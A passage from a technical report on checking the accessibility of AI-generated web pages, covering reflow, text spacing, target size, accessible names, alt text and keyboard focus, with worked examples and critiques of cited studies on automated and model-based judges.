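Generated pages often have more basic layout faults. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (2026) examined pages written by multimodal models in different environments and classified the failures. The overall layout was at fault in 88.3 per cent of the failed cases and an individual element in 13.4 per cent, with some overlap. Many pages kept a desktop layout on a phone-sized viewport. The study measured compatibility, not conformance with WCAG, but a desktop layout that does not narrow will usually fail 1.4.10 too.

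### Wider text spacing

Some people with low vision or dyslexia read more easily when they spread text out, for example with a browser extension. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.12 Text Spacing (Level AA)* gives four values that a page must tolerate together without losing content or function:

- line height of 1.5 times the font size;
- space after paragraphs of 2 times the font size;
- letter spacing of 0.12 times the font size;
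- word spacing of 0.16 times the font size.

Authors do not have to use these values themselves. W3C based them on a study by McLeish, who found that reading speed rose as letter spacing increased to 0.25 times the font size, though the increase began to slow at 0.20.

The effect on a tight layout can be large. For example, the label "Create account" has 14 characters, counting the space. At a font size of 16 CSS pixels, with no extra spacing to begin with, letter spacing adds 14 × 1.92, or about 27 CSS pixels, and word spacing adds another 2.6. A button of fixed width with less than 30 CSS pixels to spare will wrap the label, cut it off or let it spill over the edge. Wrapping is harmless if the button can grow taller.

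A program can add the four values to the page's styles and take another screenshot, which a judge checks for text that is cut off or overlaps. As with enlargement, an ellipsis is acceptable if the reader has a way to see the missing words. The criterion does not cover text drawn on an HTML canvas, because it counts as an image of text. Only the code shows that text is on a canvas.

### Finding reflow failures automatically

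Standard checkers may provide little information about these three criteria. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran three checkers, including axe-core, on 90 websites built by coding agents. The checkers found violations of 13 criteria, but none of 1.4.4, 1.4.10 or 1.4.12. Many generated pages keep a desktop layout on small screens, so this is probably due more to how the audits were done than to the websites meeting these criteria. The audits used snapshots taken while a program carried out tasks such as creating a recipe, and those tasks did not require zooming or narrowing the page.

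Specialised tools compare a page with itself at different widths. *Repairing Responsive Layout Failures Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes ReDeCheck, a tool by Walsh and colleagues that records the relative positions of elements at each width. It looks for changes that suggest a fault, such as elements colliding, sticking out of their container or crossing the edge of the viewport. An early version needed an older copy of the page for comparison, which a newly generated page does not have, but a later version works without one. Positions alone can mislead, because two boxes may overlap only in their transparent parts, which no reader would notice.

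Checking that elements are correctly positioned also doesn't establish whether readers can still reach everything. *Automatically Detecting Reflow Accessibility Issues in Responsive Web Pages* presents an earlier technique for detecting content and functions that disappear between versions of a page. Yirui He, Ziyao He and colleagues address the same problem with multimodal models in *ReFLAIR* (2026). They argue that existing tools either analyse the page statically, and so miss how it appears to users, or cover only one aspect of accessibility, such as keyboard operation.

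ReFLAIR first extracts the page's informational and interactive widgets, then compares their presence and behaviour in the original and reflowed layouts. A widget that seems to be missing may be further down the page or inside a closed menu, so the tool scrolls and uses a language model to choose which parts of the interface to expand. The criterion likewise distinguishes content that has moved from content that is gone.

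On 24 web pages, ReFLAIR outperformed five other techniques by at least 20.49 per cent in precision (the share of reported problems that are real) and at least 55.40 per cent in recall (the share of real problems that it reports). When the researchers removed parts of the method in an ablation study, they found that scrolling and expansion were essential to its accuracy. The results were consistent when they extended the set to 36 pages and tried other models and viewports. These comparisons don't show how many problems ReFLAIR itself misses. If the gain in recall is relative, ReFLAIR could have found 62 per cent of real problems where another tool found 40, or 93 per cent where another found 60. The ablation result is more useful to anyone designing a judge, because it suggests that a model comparing two still pictures would make many mistakes that a model able to open menus would avoid.

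### Minimum target size and the spacing exception

A target is the region of the screen that responds to a click or tap. Under 2.5.8, Target Size (Minimum), a square of 24 by 24 CSS pixels, aligned with the page, must fit completely inside it. W3C lists five exceptions:

- Spacing: a smaller target passes if it is far enough from its neighbours.
- Equivalent: another control on the page does the same thing and is large enough.
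- Inline: the target is in a sentence, or the line height of the surrounding text limits its size.
- User agent control: the browser sets the size and the author has not changed it, as with the days in a standard date picker.
- Essential: the size or position is part of the information, as with pins on a map, or the law requires it.

An undersized target meets the spacing exception if a circle 24 CSS pixels in diameter, centred on its bounding box, does not intersect another target or the circle of another undersized target. The bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that contains the target.

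The icon buttons on the sign-up page are 20 CSS pixels wide with a gap of 2, so their centres are 10 + 2 + 10 = 22 CSS pixels apart. Each circle has a radius of 12, so two circles overlap if their centres are less than 24 apart, and the buttons fail. With a gap of 4, the centres would be 24 apart and the circles would only touch, which W3C counts as a pass.

The necessary gap depends on the size of the neighbouring button. If one of the two buttons grew to 24 by 24 CSS pixels and the gap stayed at 2 CSS pixels, both would pass. The larger button would no longer need a circle, and the smaller one's circle would extend 12 CSS pixels from its centre, just to the edge of the larger button. A checker that always requires 4 CSS pixels between controls would reject this arrangement.

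The spacing exception has some practical basis, since touchscreens generally work out which control is nearest to the user's finger. But it also allows very small buttons that have no close neighbours, and W3C recommends meeting the minimum size even when the exception applies. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.5 Target Size (Enhanced) (Level AAA)* describes a stricter criterion, which requires 44 by 44 CSS pixels and keeps the other four exceptions, slightly reworded, but not the spacing one. The icon buttons fail this criterion however far apart they are.

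Huq and colleagues found violations of 2.5.8 on 13 of their 90 websites, with an average of ten affected elements on each. All 13 sites were meal planners, which have many repeated buttons for adding and removing items or changing quantities. The course catalogues and travel journals had none. A benchmark of articles and landing pages would therefore show little about how well a model handles target size.

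### Measuring a target in a screenshot

The device pixel ratio is the number of image pixels the browser draws for each CSS pixel in each direction. At a ratio of 2, the icon buttons are 20 CSS pixels wide but 40 image pixels wide, so a judge who mistakes image pixels for CSS pixels would pass them. Zooming in also makes the buttons larger in the screenshot, but they remain 20 CSS pixels wide at any zoom level, so the ability to zoom in does not satisfy the criterion.

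Shrinking the screenshot causes the opposite problem. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on pages rendered at 1200 by 1500 pixels and reduced to 448 by 544. At that width, each CSS pixel covers about 0.37 of an image pixel (448 / 1200).

| Distance on the sign-up page | CSS pixels | Screenshot at ratio 2 | 1200-pixel page reduced to 448 |
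|---|---|---|---|
| Width of an icon button | 20 | 40 | 7.5 |
| Required width | 24 | 48 | 9.0 |
| Between centres, with a gap of 2 | 22 | 44 | 8.2 |
| Between centres, with a gap of 4 | 24 | 48 | 9.0 |
| The failing gap | 2 | 4 | 0.7 |
| The passing gap | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |

In the resized image, button centres spaced 22 CSS pixels apart differ from centres spaced 24 apart by about three quarters of a pixel. Resizing also blends neighbouring pixels, so the gap between the buttons may appear only as a slightly paler column. A judge can still recognise that a button a few pixels high is too small, but it can't reliably judge sizes or spacings close to the threshold. The height shrinks by a slightly different factor, 544 / 1500, so a square button is no longer exactly square.

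Even a sharp screenshot is ambiguous without a record of the capture settings. An image 2400 pixels wide could show a 1200-pixel viewport at a device pixel ratio of 2 or a 2400-pixel viewport at a ratio of 1. A button that measures 40 pixels in the image would fail the size requirement in the first case and pass in the second. The record should include the viewport size, device pixel ratio, zoom level and any later resizing.

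### The visible shape and the clickable area

Even when the capture settings are known exactly, a screenshot shows only the size of what the browser drew, which can differ from the size of the target. Padding, the space between an element's content and its border, is usually part of the target. A 16-pixel icon with 4 pixels of transparent padding on each side has a target of 24 by 24 pixels, although only the icon is visible. A target can also be smaller than it looks. A product card 300 pixels wide may look like one large button but respond only to clicks on its title, a line of text perhaps 18 pixels high.

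A program running in the browser can read each element's box in CSS pixels, including padding. This avoids the scaling problem and works well for plain rectangular buttons, but the box can overstate the usable size of other shapes. A round button 24 pixels across has a 24-by-24 box, but a square that size does not fit inside the circle, so the button is undersized and has to rely on spacing. It would need a diameter of about 34 pixels to contain the square. A 20-pixel square turned by 45 degrees has a bounding box 28 pixels wide, but the largest upright square inside it is only 14 pixels wide. The button's box also leaves out any invisible layer that developers attach to enlarge the target.

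Hit-testing handles many of these cases. The program gives the browser a point on the page, and the browser returns the topmost element there. By repeating this over a fine grid, the program can map each control's clickable region, accounting for rounded corners and invisible layers. It can also detect overlaps, which W3C excludes from a target's size unless both targets do the same thing. If a developer extended both icon buttons by 2 pixels on every side without moving them, they would overlap in a strip 2 pixels wide. Each would then count as only 22 pixels wide, and because their centres would still be 22 pixels apart, they would fail as before.

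The map is valid only for the page's current state. If a cookie banner covers the form, hit-testing returns the banner. W3C does not apply the requirement to the form's targets while the banner hides them, but the banner's own buttons must comply. The program also has to work out which elements belong together, because hit-testing a point on a button may return the icon inside it, and clicking a checkbox's label also toggles the checkbox.

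Hit-testing finds the topmost element at a point but does not show whether that element responds to a click. At the "Create account" control it returns a div, which a checker that measures only links, buttons and form fields would skip. A script may also receive clicks from a whole card but ignore those outside the title. To find out which areas respond, a program has to click at several points and observe what happens, reloading the page between attempts because any click might submit the form.

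## Names, roles and alternative text

Clicking the "Create account" control shows that it works with a mouse, but a blind visitor depends on the browser to report the control's name and that it is a button. A judge can check from the accessibility tree alone whether a control has a name and a role, as criterion 4.1.2 requires, but usually has to look at the page as well to tell whether they are correct.

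### Roles and the div that looks like a button

Most HTML elements have a built-in role. According to W3C's *ARIA in HTML* (2026), a button element has the role button, an email field has the role textbox, and a div has only the role generic. Some roles depend on context. A section element becomes a region, which screen reader users can jump to, only if it has an accessible name. Some browsers also stop exposing a list as a list when the style sheet removes its bullets. A program that reads the tags one by one will therefore get some roles wrong.

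Developers can change an element's role with ARIA, but this does not change what the element does. Assistive technology reports a link with aria-disabled="true" as disabled, but the link still works when someone clicks it. W3C's *Notes on ARIA Use in HTML* (2018) explains that a developer who builds a button from a non-interactive element has to add the role with ARIA and the behaviour with a script, and recommends using a real button instead.

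In *AI-Generated UI Is Inaccessible by Default*, Pawar compares a button containing the word "Account" with a clickable div containing the same word. A style sheet can make the two look identical, but the browser exposes them differently. The button has the role button, the name "Account" and can take keyboard focus. The div has the role generic, has no name and cannot take focus. On the sign-up page, a screen reader still reads "Create account" as ordinary text, so a blind visitor hears the words but gets no sign that they do anything.

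Pawar also examines a navigation sidebar of the kind AI coding tools typically generate and finds ten failures in 29 lines of code. The sidebar's title is a styled div, its icon has no name, and an arrow shows whether a menu is open but the code doesn't indicate it. When the prompt included detailed accessibility rules, the new version had a navigation region, a real heading, lists, and buttons with their expanded state marked in the code. Pawar reports seeing clickable divs in the vast majority of interactive components over two months of testing several tools, but gives no counts, so this is a practitioner's impression.

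### How the browser computes a name

An element can have several pieces of text that might serve as its name, and the browser uses a fixed order of preference. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft, sets out the procedure. Leaving out some special cases, the browser goes through these steps and stops at the first that produces any text:

1. If the element's role does not allow a name, the name is empty and the computation ends.
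2. If the attribute aria-labelledby refers to other elements on the page, the browser joins their text in the order listed.
3. If there is an aria-label attribute, the browser uses its value.
4. If HTML has its own way of naming the element, the browser uses that, such as the label of a form field or the alt text of an image.
5. If the role allows it, as with buttons and links, the browser collects the text inside the element, including the alt text of any images there.
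6. If nothing else has produced a name, the browser uses the title attribute, which also supplies the tooltip.

Suppose one of the sign-up page's icon buttons reveals the password and contains a drawing of an eye but no text. The language model has given it an aria-label of "Show password", a title of "Toggle", and an aria-labelledby attribute that refers to an element called "pw-rules". If that element exists and reads "At least 12 characters", that text becomes the button's name. If the model misspelt the reference and no such element exists, the browser ignores the attribute and uses the aria-label, "Show password". The page looks the same either way, and a judge who reads only the button's line of HTML cannot tell which name a screen reader will speak.

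The first step affects the "Create account" div. A developer might try to repair it by adding aria-label="Create account", but a div's generic role does not allow a name, so the computed name stays empty. A judge that searches the source for aria-label would find one and might pass the control. Adding role="button" gives the div a name, because the browser can then use the text inside.

A control's name can also differ from the text visible on the screen. W3C does not count text as hidden if it is fully transparent, off-screen or behind another element, so such text can name a control even though sighted visitors can't see it. Even text that a style rule hides becomes part of a name if aria-labelledby refers to it directly. A name can also change during use. If a checkbox has the label "Remind me every 7 days" and the 7 is an editable field, the checkbox's name includes whatever number the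 visitor has entered.

An element can also have an accessible description, which screen readers usually speak after the name. The grey helper text under the email field can serve as the field's description if the field's aria-describedby attribute refers to it. Without that reference, a screen reader user who moves straight to the field may not hear the text, even though sighted visitors can see that it belongs to the field.

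### Headings, form labels and page language

The elements h1 to h6 have the role heading and a level from 1 to 6. From a screenshot, a judge can at best guess the level by the size and weight of the text, since a style sheet can make an h4 larger than an h2. To check criterion 1.3.1, the judge therefore has to look up what the accessibility tree contains at each place that looks like a heading.

The word "Email" above a field can be a label element connected to the field or an unconnected paragraph, and the two can look identical. Only the connected label gives the field a name through step 4. If a field has no label, the browser may use the field's placeholder text as its name.

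The lang attribute on the outermost HTML element specifies the page's language. Screen readers use it to choose pronunciation rules, and criterion 3.1.1 requires it at level A. *AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) presents a system that detects and corrects accessibility faults in HTML. Its sample page, about vitamins, has no lang attribute, and the corrected version adds lang="en". A vision-language model can easily recognise from a screenshot that the text is English, but the screenshot doesn't show whether the attribute is there. The attribute can also be present but wrong. A Spanish page generated from an English template may still have lang="en", and a screen reader would then read the Spanish words with English pronunciation.

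### Guessing roles from pixels

Models can infer much of this information from a picture, which helps people whose software doesn't provide it. In *Screen Recognition*, Zhang, de Greef and colleagues (2021) at Apple built a system for iPhone apps that did not describe their controls to the screen reader. They collected 77,637 screens from 4,068 apps, and forty workers drew a box around each visible element and labelled its type, such as slider, text field or icon. The researchers used these annotations to train a detection model that locates and classifies the elements of new screens from pixels alone.

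The model reached a mean average precision of 71.3 per cent, a score lowered by both missed elements and false detections. It did best on toggle switches, at more than 90 per cent, and worst on ticked checkboxes, at 27.4 per cent, because it often misclassified them as icons. A second model predicted whether an icon was clickable. Screen reader users told the researchers that a false "button" was more confusing than a missing one, so they set the model's threshold for 90.0 per cent precision, which left recall at 73.6 per cent. Nine screen reader users tried the system on apps of their choice and could use some that had previously been inaccessible.

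A good guess helps these users by replacing missing information, but an accessibility judge has to find out whether the information is missing. Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' annotations with the elements that each app exposed to the screen reader. On 59 per cent of screens, at least one visible element had no match among the exposed elements, and 94 per cent of the apps had at least one such screen. Some of these elements were probably decorative, and a few apps have their own screen reader support, so not every gap is a fault. But where the gap is a fault, a model can recognise the element correctly and still be wrong about what the app exposes.

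The same would happen with the "Create account" control. A vision-language model that looks at the screenshot will call it a button, which is what the control should be. If the judge treats that answer as the control's actual role, it passes a control that has no role. The judge can find the defect by comparing the answer with the accessibility tree, where the control appears as a generic element.

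### Alternative text: three ways to get it wrong

To check alt text for criterion 1.1.1, a judge needs the text from the DOM, the image it describes, and enough of the surrounding page to know whether the image adds any information. For example, the sign-up page's illustration might show a phone with a six-digit code on its screen, so that visitors know they will need their phone to register. If nothing else on the page mentions the code, the illustration adds information.

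An image whose alt text is the single word "image" passes W3C's test rule *Image has non-empty accessible name*, which requires only that an image have some name or be marked as decorative. An alt attribute containing only a space would fail, because the browser trims the space and leaves the name empty. Fathallah and colleagues call a missing alt attribute a syntactic violation and a meaningless one a semantic violation. They note that axe-core can confirm that alt text is present but not that it conveys the image's content.

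A judge can reject the alt text "image" without seeing the picture, because the word would not adequately describe any picture. W3C treats placeholder text and file names as failures of 1.1.1 for this reason, and a fixed rule with a list of such words could catch many of them. Writing a replacement is harder. The vitamin page in *AccessGuru* has a picture with alt="image", and the corrected version reads "Woman reading vitamin box label while standing in a pharmacy aisle." Someone with only the HTML could infer only the first word of that description from the file name, woman.jpg.

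If the alt text is empty, the illustration is marked as decorative and screen readers skip it, so blind visitors would not learn about the code until they had to provide it. Rule-based checks generally accept an empty alt attribute, as axe-core's rules did on the OpenStax page. W3C's *Image not in the accessibility tree is decorative*, a proposed test rule, tests whether the picture really is decorative, which W3C distinguishes from whether the author marked it as decorative. In its examples, a photograph of fireworks next to the words "Happy new year!" passes with an empty alt attribute, and a company logo fails.

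The surrounding text can change whether an image's alt text passes. If a line below the illustration said "We will send a six-digit code to your phone", visitors would miss no information if they didn't hear about the picture. W3C's *Image accessible name is descriptive* gives a similar example, a PDF icon with empty alt text beside the words "PDF document". The icon is informative, but the adjacent text already describes it. A judge who received only the cropped icon and its alt text would wrongly report a violation.

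The hardest error to detect is fluent alt text that describes the wrong picture. Suppose an illustration of a phone has the alt text "A woman smiling at a laptop in a café". A judge reading the HTML has no reason to doubt this text, because it is specific and grammatical and suits a sign-up page, while one looking at the screenshot sees the phone but not the alt text. Generated pages may be especially prone to this error, since a language model can write alt text for an image file it has never processed. The failing examples in W3C's rule are of this kind. In one, the W3C logo has the alt text "ERCIM logo", which names another organisation.

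The table gives the verdicts three judges could reach on the illustration. The rule checks only whether an image has a non-empty name or is marked as decorative.

| Alt text | Rule for presence | Judge with the HTML only | Judge with HTML and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "image" | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Empty, and no other text mentions the code | Pass | Cannot tell | Fail |
| Empty, and the text below explains the code | Pass | Cannot tell | Pass |
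| "A woman smiling at a laptop in a café" | Pass | Probably pass | Fail |
| "Phone showing a six-digit sign-up code" | Pass | Probably pass | Pass |

An image's description can be accurate but inadequate. "A phone on a yellow background" might be accurate, but it omits the code shown in the image, and W3C requires the name to serve the same purpose as the image. The judge therefore has to work out why the image is on the page as well as what it depicts.

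A program that collects image elements from the DOM will miss a picture set in the style sheet as the background of a div. Both of W3C's rules on image content leave such backgrounds to a separate test. A screenshot shows the picture however the author inserted it, so it is a useful check on whether the program's list of images is complete.

The accessibility tree also depends on the browser. The Mozilla bug report *Firefox ignores alt="" for images if title is supplied* describes Firefox adding an image with empty alt text to the tree because the image also had a title. The report's author argues that Firefox should have left the image out, but concedes that the specification is unclear. A judge's record should therefore include the browser that produced the tree.

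### Label in Name

Criterion 2.5.3, Label in Name, requires that if a control has a visible text label, its accessible name contains that text. Checking this means comparing the screen with the accessibility tree. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* explains that the criterion mainly helps people who use speech input.

Suppose the developer replaces the "Create account" div with a real button and adds aria-label="Register now". The aria-label overrides the text inside the button, so the button's accessible name is "Register now". A speech user who says "click create account" gets no response. The button satisfies 4.1.2 because it has a role and a name, and it looks fine in the screenshot. A judge needs both the visible text and the accessible name to detect the failure. A speech user could also activate the button by accident, because its name is a command that isn't shown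 on the screen.

The original div fails too. It has visible label text but no accessible name, which W3C lists as a failure of 1.3.1, 2.5.3 and 4.1.2. These failures are separate from any keyboard problems.

W3C's *Technique G208* gives a simple test, which is that the name contains the same letters in the same order as the visible label. One of its examples is a button that shows "Send" and has the extra word "Mail" for screen readers only. Its name is "Send Mail", which contains the label. A program can make this comparison easily once it has the two strings, but it needs some allowances:

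- Capital letters and most punctuation do not matter, so a button that shows "Next…" can have the name "Next".
- Text in brackets is optional, so a field labelled "Name (required)" can have the name "Name", provided the code conveys the requirement in another way.
- Characters used as symbols are not labels. A "B" on a text editor's toolbar stands for bold, and its name should be the function.
- Mathematical expressions do count as labels, and the name should keep the formula. A visitor may read "11×3=33" aloud as "times" or as "multiplied by", so a version spelt out in words could fail to match.

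Finding a control's visible label is harder than comparing it with the accessible name. W3C advises evaluators to count only the text right next to the control. This text is usually to the left of or above a text field, and to the right of a checkbox. Headings and instructions do not count. Placeholder text may count if there is no other text nearby, because someone using speech input would probably try saying it. These rules depend on position on the screen, so a judge needs the layout or a screenshot to apply them.

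The criterion also covers images of text. If the button is a picture of the words "Join free" with the alt text "Register", the DOM contains only "Register", so a program that compares DOM text with the accessible name finds nothing wrong. It would have to read the picture, for instance with OCR, to detect the mismatch. The icon buttons on the sign-up page have no visible text, so 2.5.3 does not apply to them, but they still need names under 4.1.2.

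### A test of judges that read only the HTML

Language models can assess whether a name is meaningful, which fixed rules mostly cannot. Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026), in *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, tested how well they do this. They generated 300 pages with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. They made 721 altered copies, each with one deliberate fault of a known type, such as alt="image", a link that reads "Click here" or a heading unrelated to its section. The same three models acted as judges, using the HTML and a prompt that defined the fault types.

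Overall recall on the injected faults was 83.7 per cent for Claude, 91.7 for Gemini and 79.9 for GPT. The table gives recall by type of fault, in per cent.

| Injected fault | All judges | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic alt text | 95 | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| Vague link text | 88 | 92 | 94 | 81 |
| Generic button label | 85 | 82 | 92 | 82 |
| Heading that does not match its section | 68 | 83 | 78 | 51 |
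| Generic or inaccurate ARIA label | 85 | 72 | 94 | 88 |
| Meaningless form label | 85 | 83 | 92 | 82 |

A judge can recognise "Click here" as vague from the words alone, but it has to compare a heading with the section below to find a mismatch, which probably explains the lower scores for mismatched headings. The HTML contains all the necessary text, so a better model could score higher without any new evidence.

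That is not true of alt text, because the judges never saw the images. The score of 95 per cent shows that they can spot a generic description, but not how they would handle a false one, such as the woman in the café. A stronger language model with the same input would have no more information. A later section covers how often various judges find failures of 1.1.1 and 4.1.2 on real pages.

High recall is also easier to achieve if a judge reports too much, since one that flagged every element would find every injected fault. Calò and colleagues do not report precision. Their other main result is that the judges found 541 violations in the 300 original pages, more than half of them generic button labels and vague links. Without a rate of false alarms, readers can't tell how many of the 541 an expert would accept.

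The paper's total of 541 violations is uncertain. One chart breaks it down into 296 generic buttons, 286 vague links, 217 cases of poor alt text, 157 ARIA problems and 130 generic form labels, but these add up to 1,086, and the chart's percentages are shares of that larger total. Another chart gives averages of 0.3 violations per page for Claude, 1.5 for Gemini and 1.8 for GPT. If each model wrote 100 pages, that makes 360 violations, and three times 360 is 1,080. The charts may therefore count each judge's reports separately, with 541 as the total after merging duplicates, but the paper does not explain the difference. The five categories also do not include heading mismatches, the type of fault the judges missed most often.

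To see whether people agreed with the models, four researchers with training in web accessibility assessed 324 elements on nine pages. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for full agreement, was about 0.24 both among the researchers and between the researchers and the models. Calò and colleagues take this as a sign that the models align with people about as well as people do with each other, but agreement this low gives little support to either group's judgments.

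Many of the researchers' disputes concerned context, such as whether "Submit" is clear enough on a page with a single form, or whether "company logo" describes a logo adequately. Against the record of injected faults, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.94, while the researchers averaged 0.23. Calò and colleagues suggest that the injected faults may follow patterns that models recognise more easily than people do, or that people vary more in how they use context. If the first explanation is right, recall on naturally occurring faults could be lower than in the table.

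The paper proposes such judges as a training reward, partly because rewarding axe-core scores alone might encourage models to write meaningless attributes. A judge used this way would need the images. In *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation* (2025), a study of documents rather than web pages, the prompt for assessing alt text gives the judge both document information and images, and lets it answer "Cannot Tell" when the information is insufficient. Judges that read only HTML could give the same answer for any description that depends on what the picture shows.

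## Focus order and keyboard operation

If the developer adds role="button" to the "Create account" div, a screen reader will announce it as a button, but the Tab key will still skip it. A judge can often work out from the code which elements take keyboard focus and in what order, but usually has to press the keys to find out how the page responds.

### How the browser orders focus

Buttons, form fields and links with an href attribute can take focus without any extra code. A div or span normally needs a tabindex attribute. The Tab key visits elements in DOM order unless tabindex changes it:

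- A value of 0 puts the element in the sequence at its place in the DOM.
- A value of −1 lets a script move focus to the element, but Tab skips it.
- A positive value moves the element ahead of all those without one. The browser visits the elements with value 1 first, then those with 2, and so on, using DOM order for ties.

Tab also skips disabled controls and anything a style rule removes from display, but it stops at elements that are only transparent or off-screen.

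CSS can change the order of items on screen without changing their order in the DOM, for example by reversing a row or placing items in any cell of a grid. If the DOM has "Next" before "Cancel" and a style rule reverses them on screen, Tab moves from right to left.

On the sign-up page, suppose the email field has tabindex="1", the three footer links have tabindex="2", and nothing else has the attribute.

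| Stop | Order on the screen | Order of the Tab key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email field | Email field |
| 2 | Password field | "Terms" link |
| 3 | "Show password" button | "Privacy" link |
| 4 | Second icon button | "Help" link |
| 5 | "Create account" | Password field |
| 6 | "Terms" link | "Show password" button |
| 7 | "Privacy" link | Second icon button |
| 8 | "Help" link | Focus leaves the page |

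A visitor who types an email address and presses Tab is taken to the footer, and has to press Tab three more times to reach the password field. Focus never reaches "Create account", which is a div. Deleting the tabindex attributes would fix the order, but the div still couldn't be reached with the keyboard.

### What the criteria require

Five criteria cover these problems. The first three are at level A and the other two at AA.

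- **2.1.1 Keyboard:** all functions work from a keyboard, without specific timing for keystrokes. Kent State University's *Keyboard Navigation* gives the one exception, functions that depend on the path of the user's movement, such as freehand drawing.
- **2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap:** if the keyboard can move focus into a component, it can also move focus out. If that takes more than Tab, the arrow keys or another standard method, the page has to tell the user how.
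- **2.4.3 Focus Order:** focus moves in an order that preserves the page's meaning and operation.
- **2.4.7 Focus Visible:** the user can see where the keyboard focus is.
- **2.4.11 Focus Not Obscured (Minimum):** other content from the author, such as a fixed header, does not completely hide the element with focus. This criterion is new in WCAG 2.2.

Criterion 2.1.1 applies to functions, so a button that keyboard users cannot reach is acceptable if another control lets them do the same thing. The sign-up page has no such alternative. Pressing Enter in a text field submits many forms, but not those with two text fields and no submit button.

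Criterion 2.4.3 can accept several focus orders for the same page, and they need not match the visual order exactly. The sign-up page fails because Tab takes visitors out of a half-finished form and into unrelated links. A focused element meets 2.4.11 if even one corner is visible, while the AAA version, 2.4.12, allows no part of it to be hidden.

### Attributes, predicted order and recorded key presses

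Attributes are the easiest evidence to collect. A program can search for positive tabindex values, click handlers on divs, links without an href, and style rules that remove the focus outline. Each of these suggests a problem without proving one. Positive tabindex values, for example, can also produce a sensible order.

Huq and colleagues used rule-based checkers on 90 websites built by coding agents and found keyboard failures among them. None of the agents had tested its own site for accessibility in these runs.

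A program can also predict the focus order without key presses by applying the browser's rules to the DOM. For the sign-up page, this produces the right-hand column of the table. Comparing the predicted order with the layout boxes reveals the jump to the footer and back. A jump can be correct, as when focus moves from the bottom of one column to the top of the next.

In *Lost in Navigation*, Winn, Chiou and Halfond (2026) studied patterns that make web pages confusing to navigate with a keyboard. They used these patterns to design a model of the interface and a set of heuristics, which significantly outperformed earlier techniques on real web pages.

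A predicted order can be wrong if a script moves focus, cancels the Tab key or adds fields as the visitor types. The order also varies by browser. Safari, for example, has traditionally skipped links unless the user changes a setting.

Only a recorded sequence of key presses shows what happens when someone operates the page by keyboard. Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues (2026) write in *Flow-A11y* that keyboard traps, loss of focus and modal leakage (focus escaping from an open dialog to the page behind it) can often be observed only after a user interacts with the page.

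### Failures that appear only in use

When a dialog opens, keyboard focus should move into it, and when the dialog closes, focus should return to the control that opened it. Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A11yLTLNav*, write such expectations in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. For a dialog d, the first expectation is:

G(openModal(d) → X focusInside(d))

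G means "always" and X means "in the next state". Whenever an action opens the dialog, focus must be inside it in the next recorded state. For a dialog that the user closes with Escape, where v is the control that opened it, the expectation is:

G(escapeClosesModal(d, v) → X(focus = v))

In one example, the user opens a dialog by pressing a "Log in" button, moves through it with Tab and presses Escape. The dialog closes, but focus goes to the document as a whole instead of returning to the button. A snapshot taken afterwards cannot show the fault, because where focus should go depends on how the user opened the dialog.

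According to W3C's guidance on keyboard interfaces, if a script hides or removes the element that has focus without moving focus elsewhere, the browser moves it to the page's body. Focus can also be lost after a small update. On one site that Ge and colleagues tested, pressing Enter on a button reduced a quantity from two to one, and the button lost focus. A user who wanted to change the quantity again would have to find the button again.

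By convention, Tab moves between components and the arrow keys move within them. A custom menu may have the correct roles and names, so that a screen reader announces it as a menu, but lack the script that responds to the Down Arrow key. The accessibility tree then looks right, but the menu does not work as users expect. It still satisfies WCAG success criterion 2.1.1 if users can reach and activate every item from the keyboard in another way.

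Ge and colleagues' tool explores a site by pressing keys chosen at random from those that suit the current state. It can press Tab and Shift+Tab anywhere, Enter and Space on controls, arrow keys inside composite widgets such as menus and date grids, and Escape in dialogs. They ran it for 30 minutes on each of 31 websites that a coding agent had generated to imitate real ones. It reported 309 failures, and two of the researchers confirmed 274 of them, a precision of 88.7 per cent. They also count usability problems that affect blind and low-vision users as failures, so not all 274 are WCAG violations.

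Two more runs had similar precision but found some different failures. The three runs together found 424 confirmed failures, and the best single run found about 65 per cent of them. A run that finds no keyboard failures is therefore weak evidence that a site has none.

### The Tab walk

A more systematic test goes through the page one Tab stop at a time:

1. Open the page at a fixed window size and take a screenshot before any control has focus.
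2. Press Tab as a real key event. Moving focus with a script would bypass any code that intercepts the key, and the browser might not draw the same focus indicator.
3. Record the active element, meaning the one with focus, along with its role, name, position and size. If it is an embedded page, look inside for the control that has focus.
4. Take a screenshot and compare the area around the element with the same area when the element did not have focus.
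5. Repeat until focus leaves the page or returns to the first element. Set a maximum number of presses in case neither happens.
6. Go back through the page with Shift+Tab, since a script may block movement in only one direction.
7. Where focus stays on one element or circles among a few, try Escape, the arrow keys, any close button and any exit key that the page mentions.
8. Activate the controls with Enter or Space, and repeat the walk in each new state, such as an open dialog or a form with error messages.

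On the sign-up page, the log would contain the seven stops in the right-hand column of the table but not "Create account", and nothing in the log would indicate that a control was missing. The program therefore needs a separate list of everything that responds to the mouse, which it can build by clicking on the page. The "Create account" div would be on that list but not in the log, so the program can flag it and then check whether any other control does the same job.

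The log alone is not enough to decide whether the focus order is acceptable. A program can record that focus went from the email field to "Terms" and came back three presses later, but a person or model has to recognise that the email and password fields belong to the same task. This is usually clear from a screenshot or the labels.

### Repeated focus and keyboard traps

Ordinary radio buttons can be mistaken for a keyboard trap because they also make the same element keep reappearing in a log. Suppose the sign-up form asks whether the account is "Personal" or "Business", with "Personal" already selected. The browser treats the two radio buttons as one Tab stop, and the arrow keys move between them.

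| Key pressed | Focus afterwards |
|---|---|
| Tab | "Personal" |
| Down Arrow | "Business" |
| Down Arrow | "Personal" |
| Space | "Personal" |
| Tab | The next control in the form |

The first four presses only move focus between the same two buttons, and the fifth shows that the user can leave them. The log is even more misleading if the program identifies elements by their name attribute. Radio buttons in a group share a name, so the first four rows appear to be the same element.

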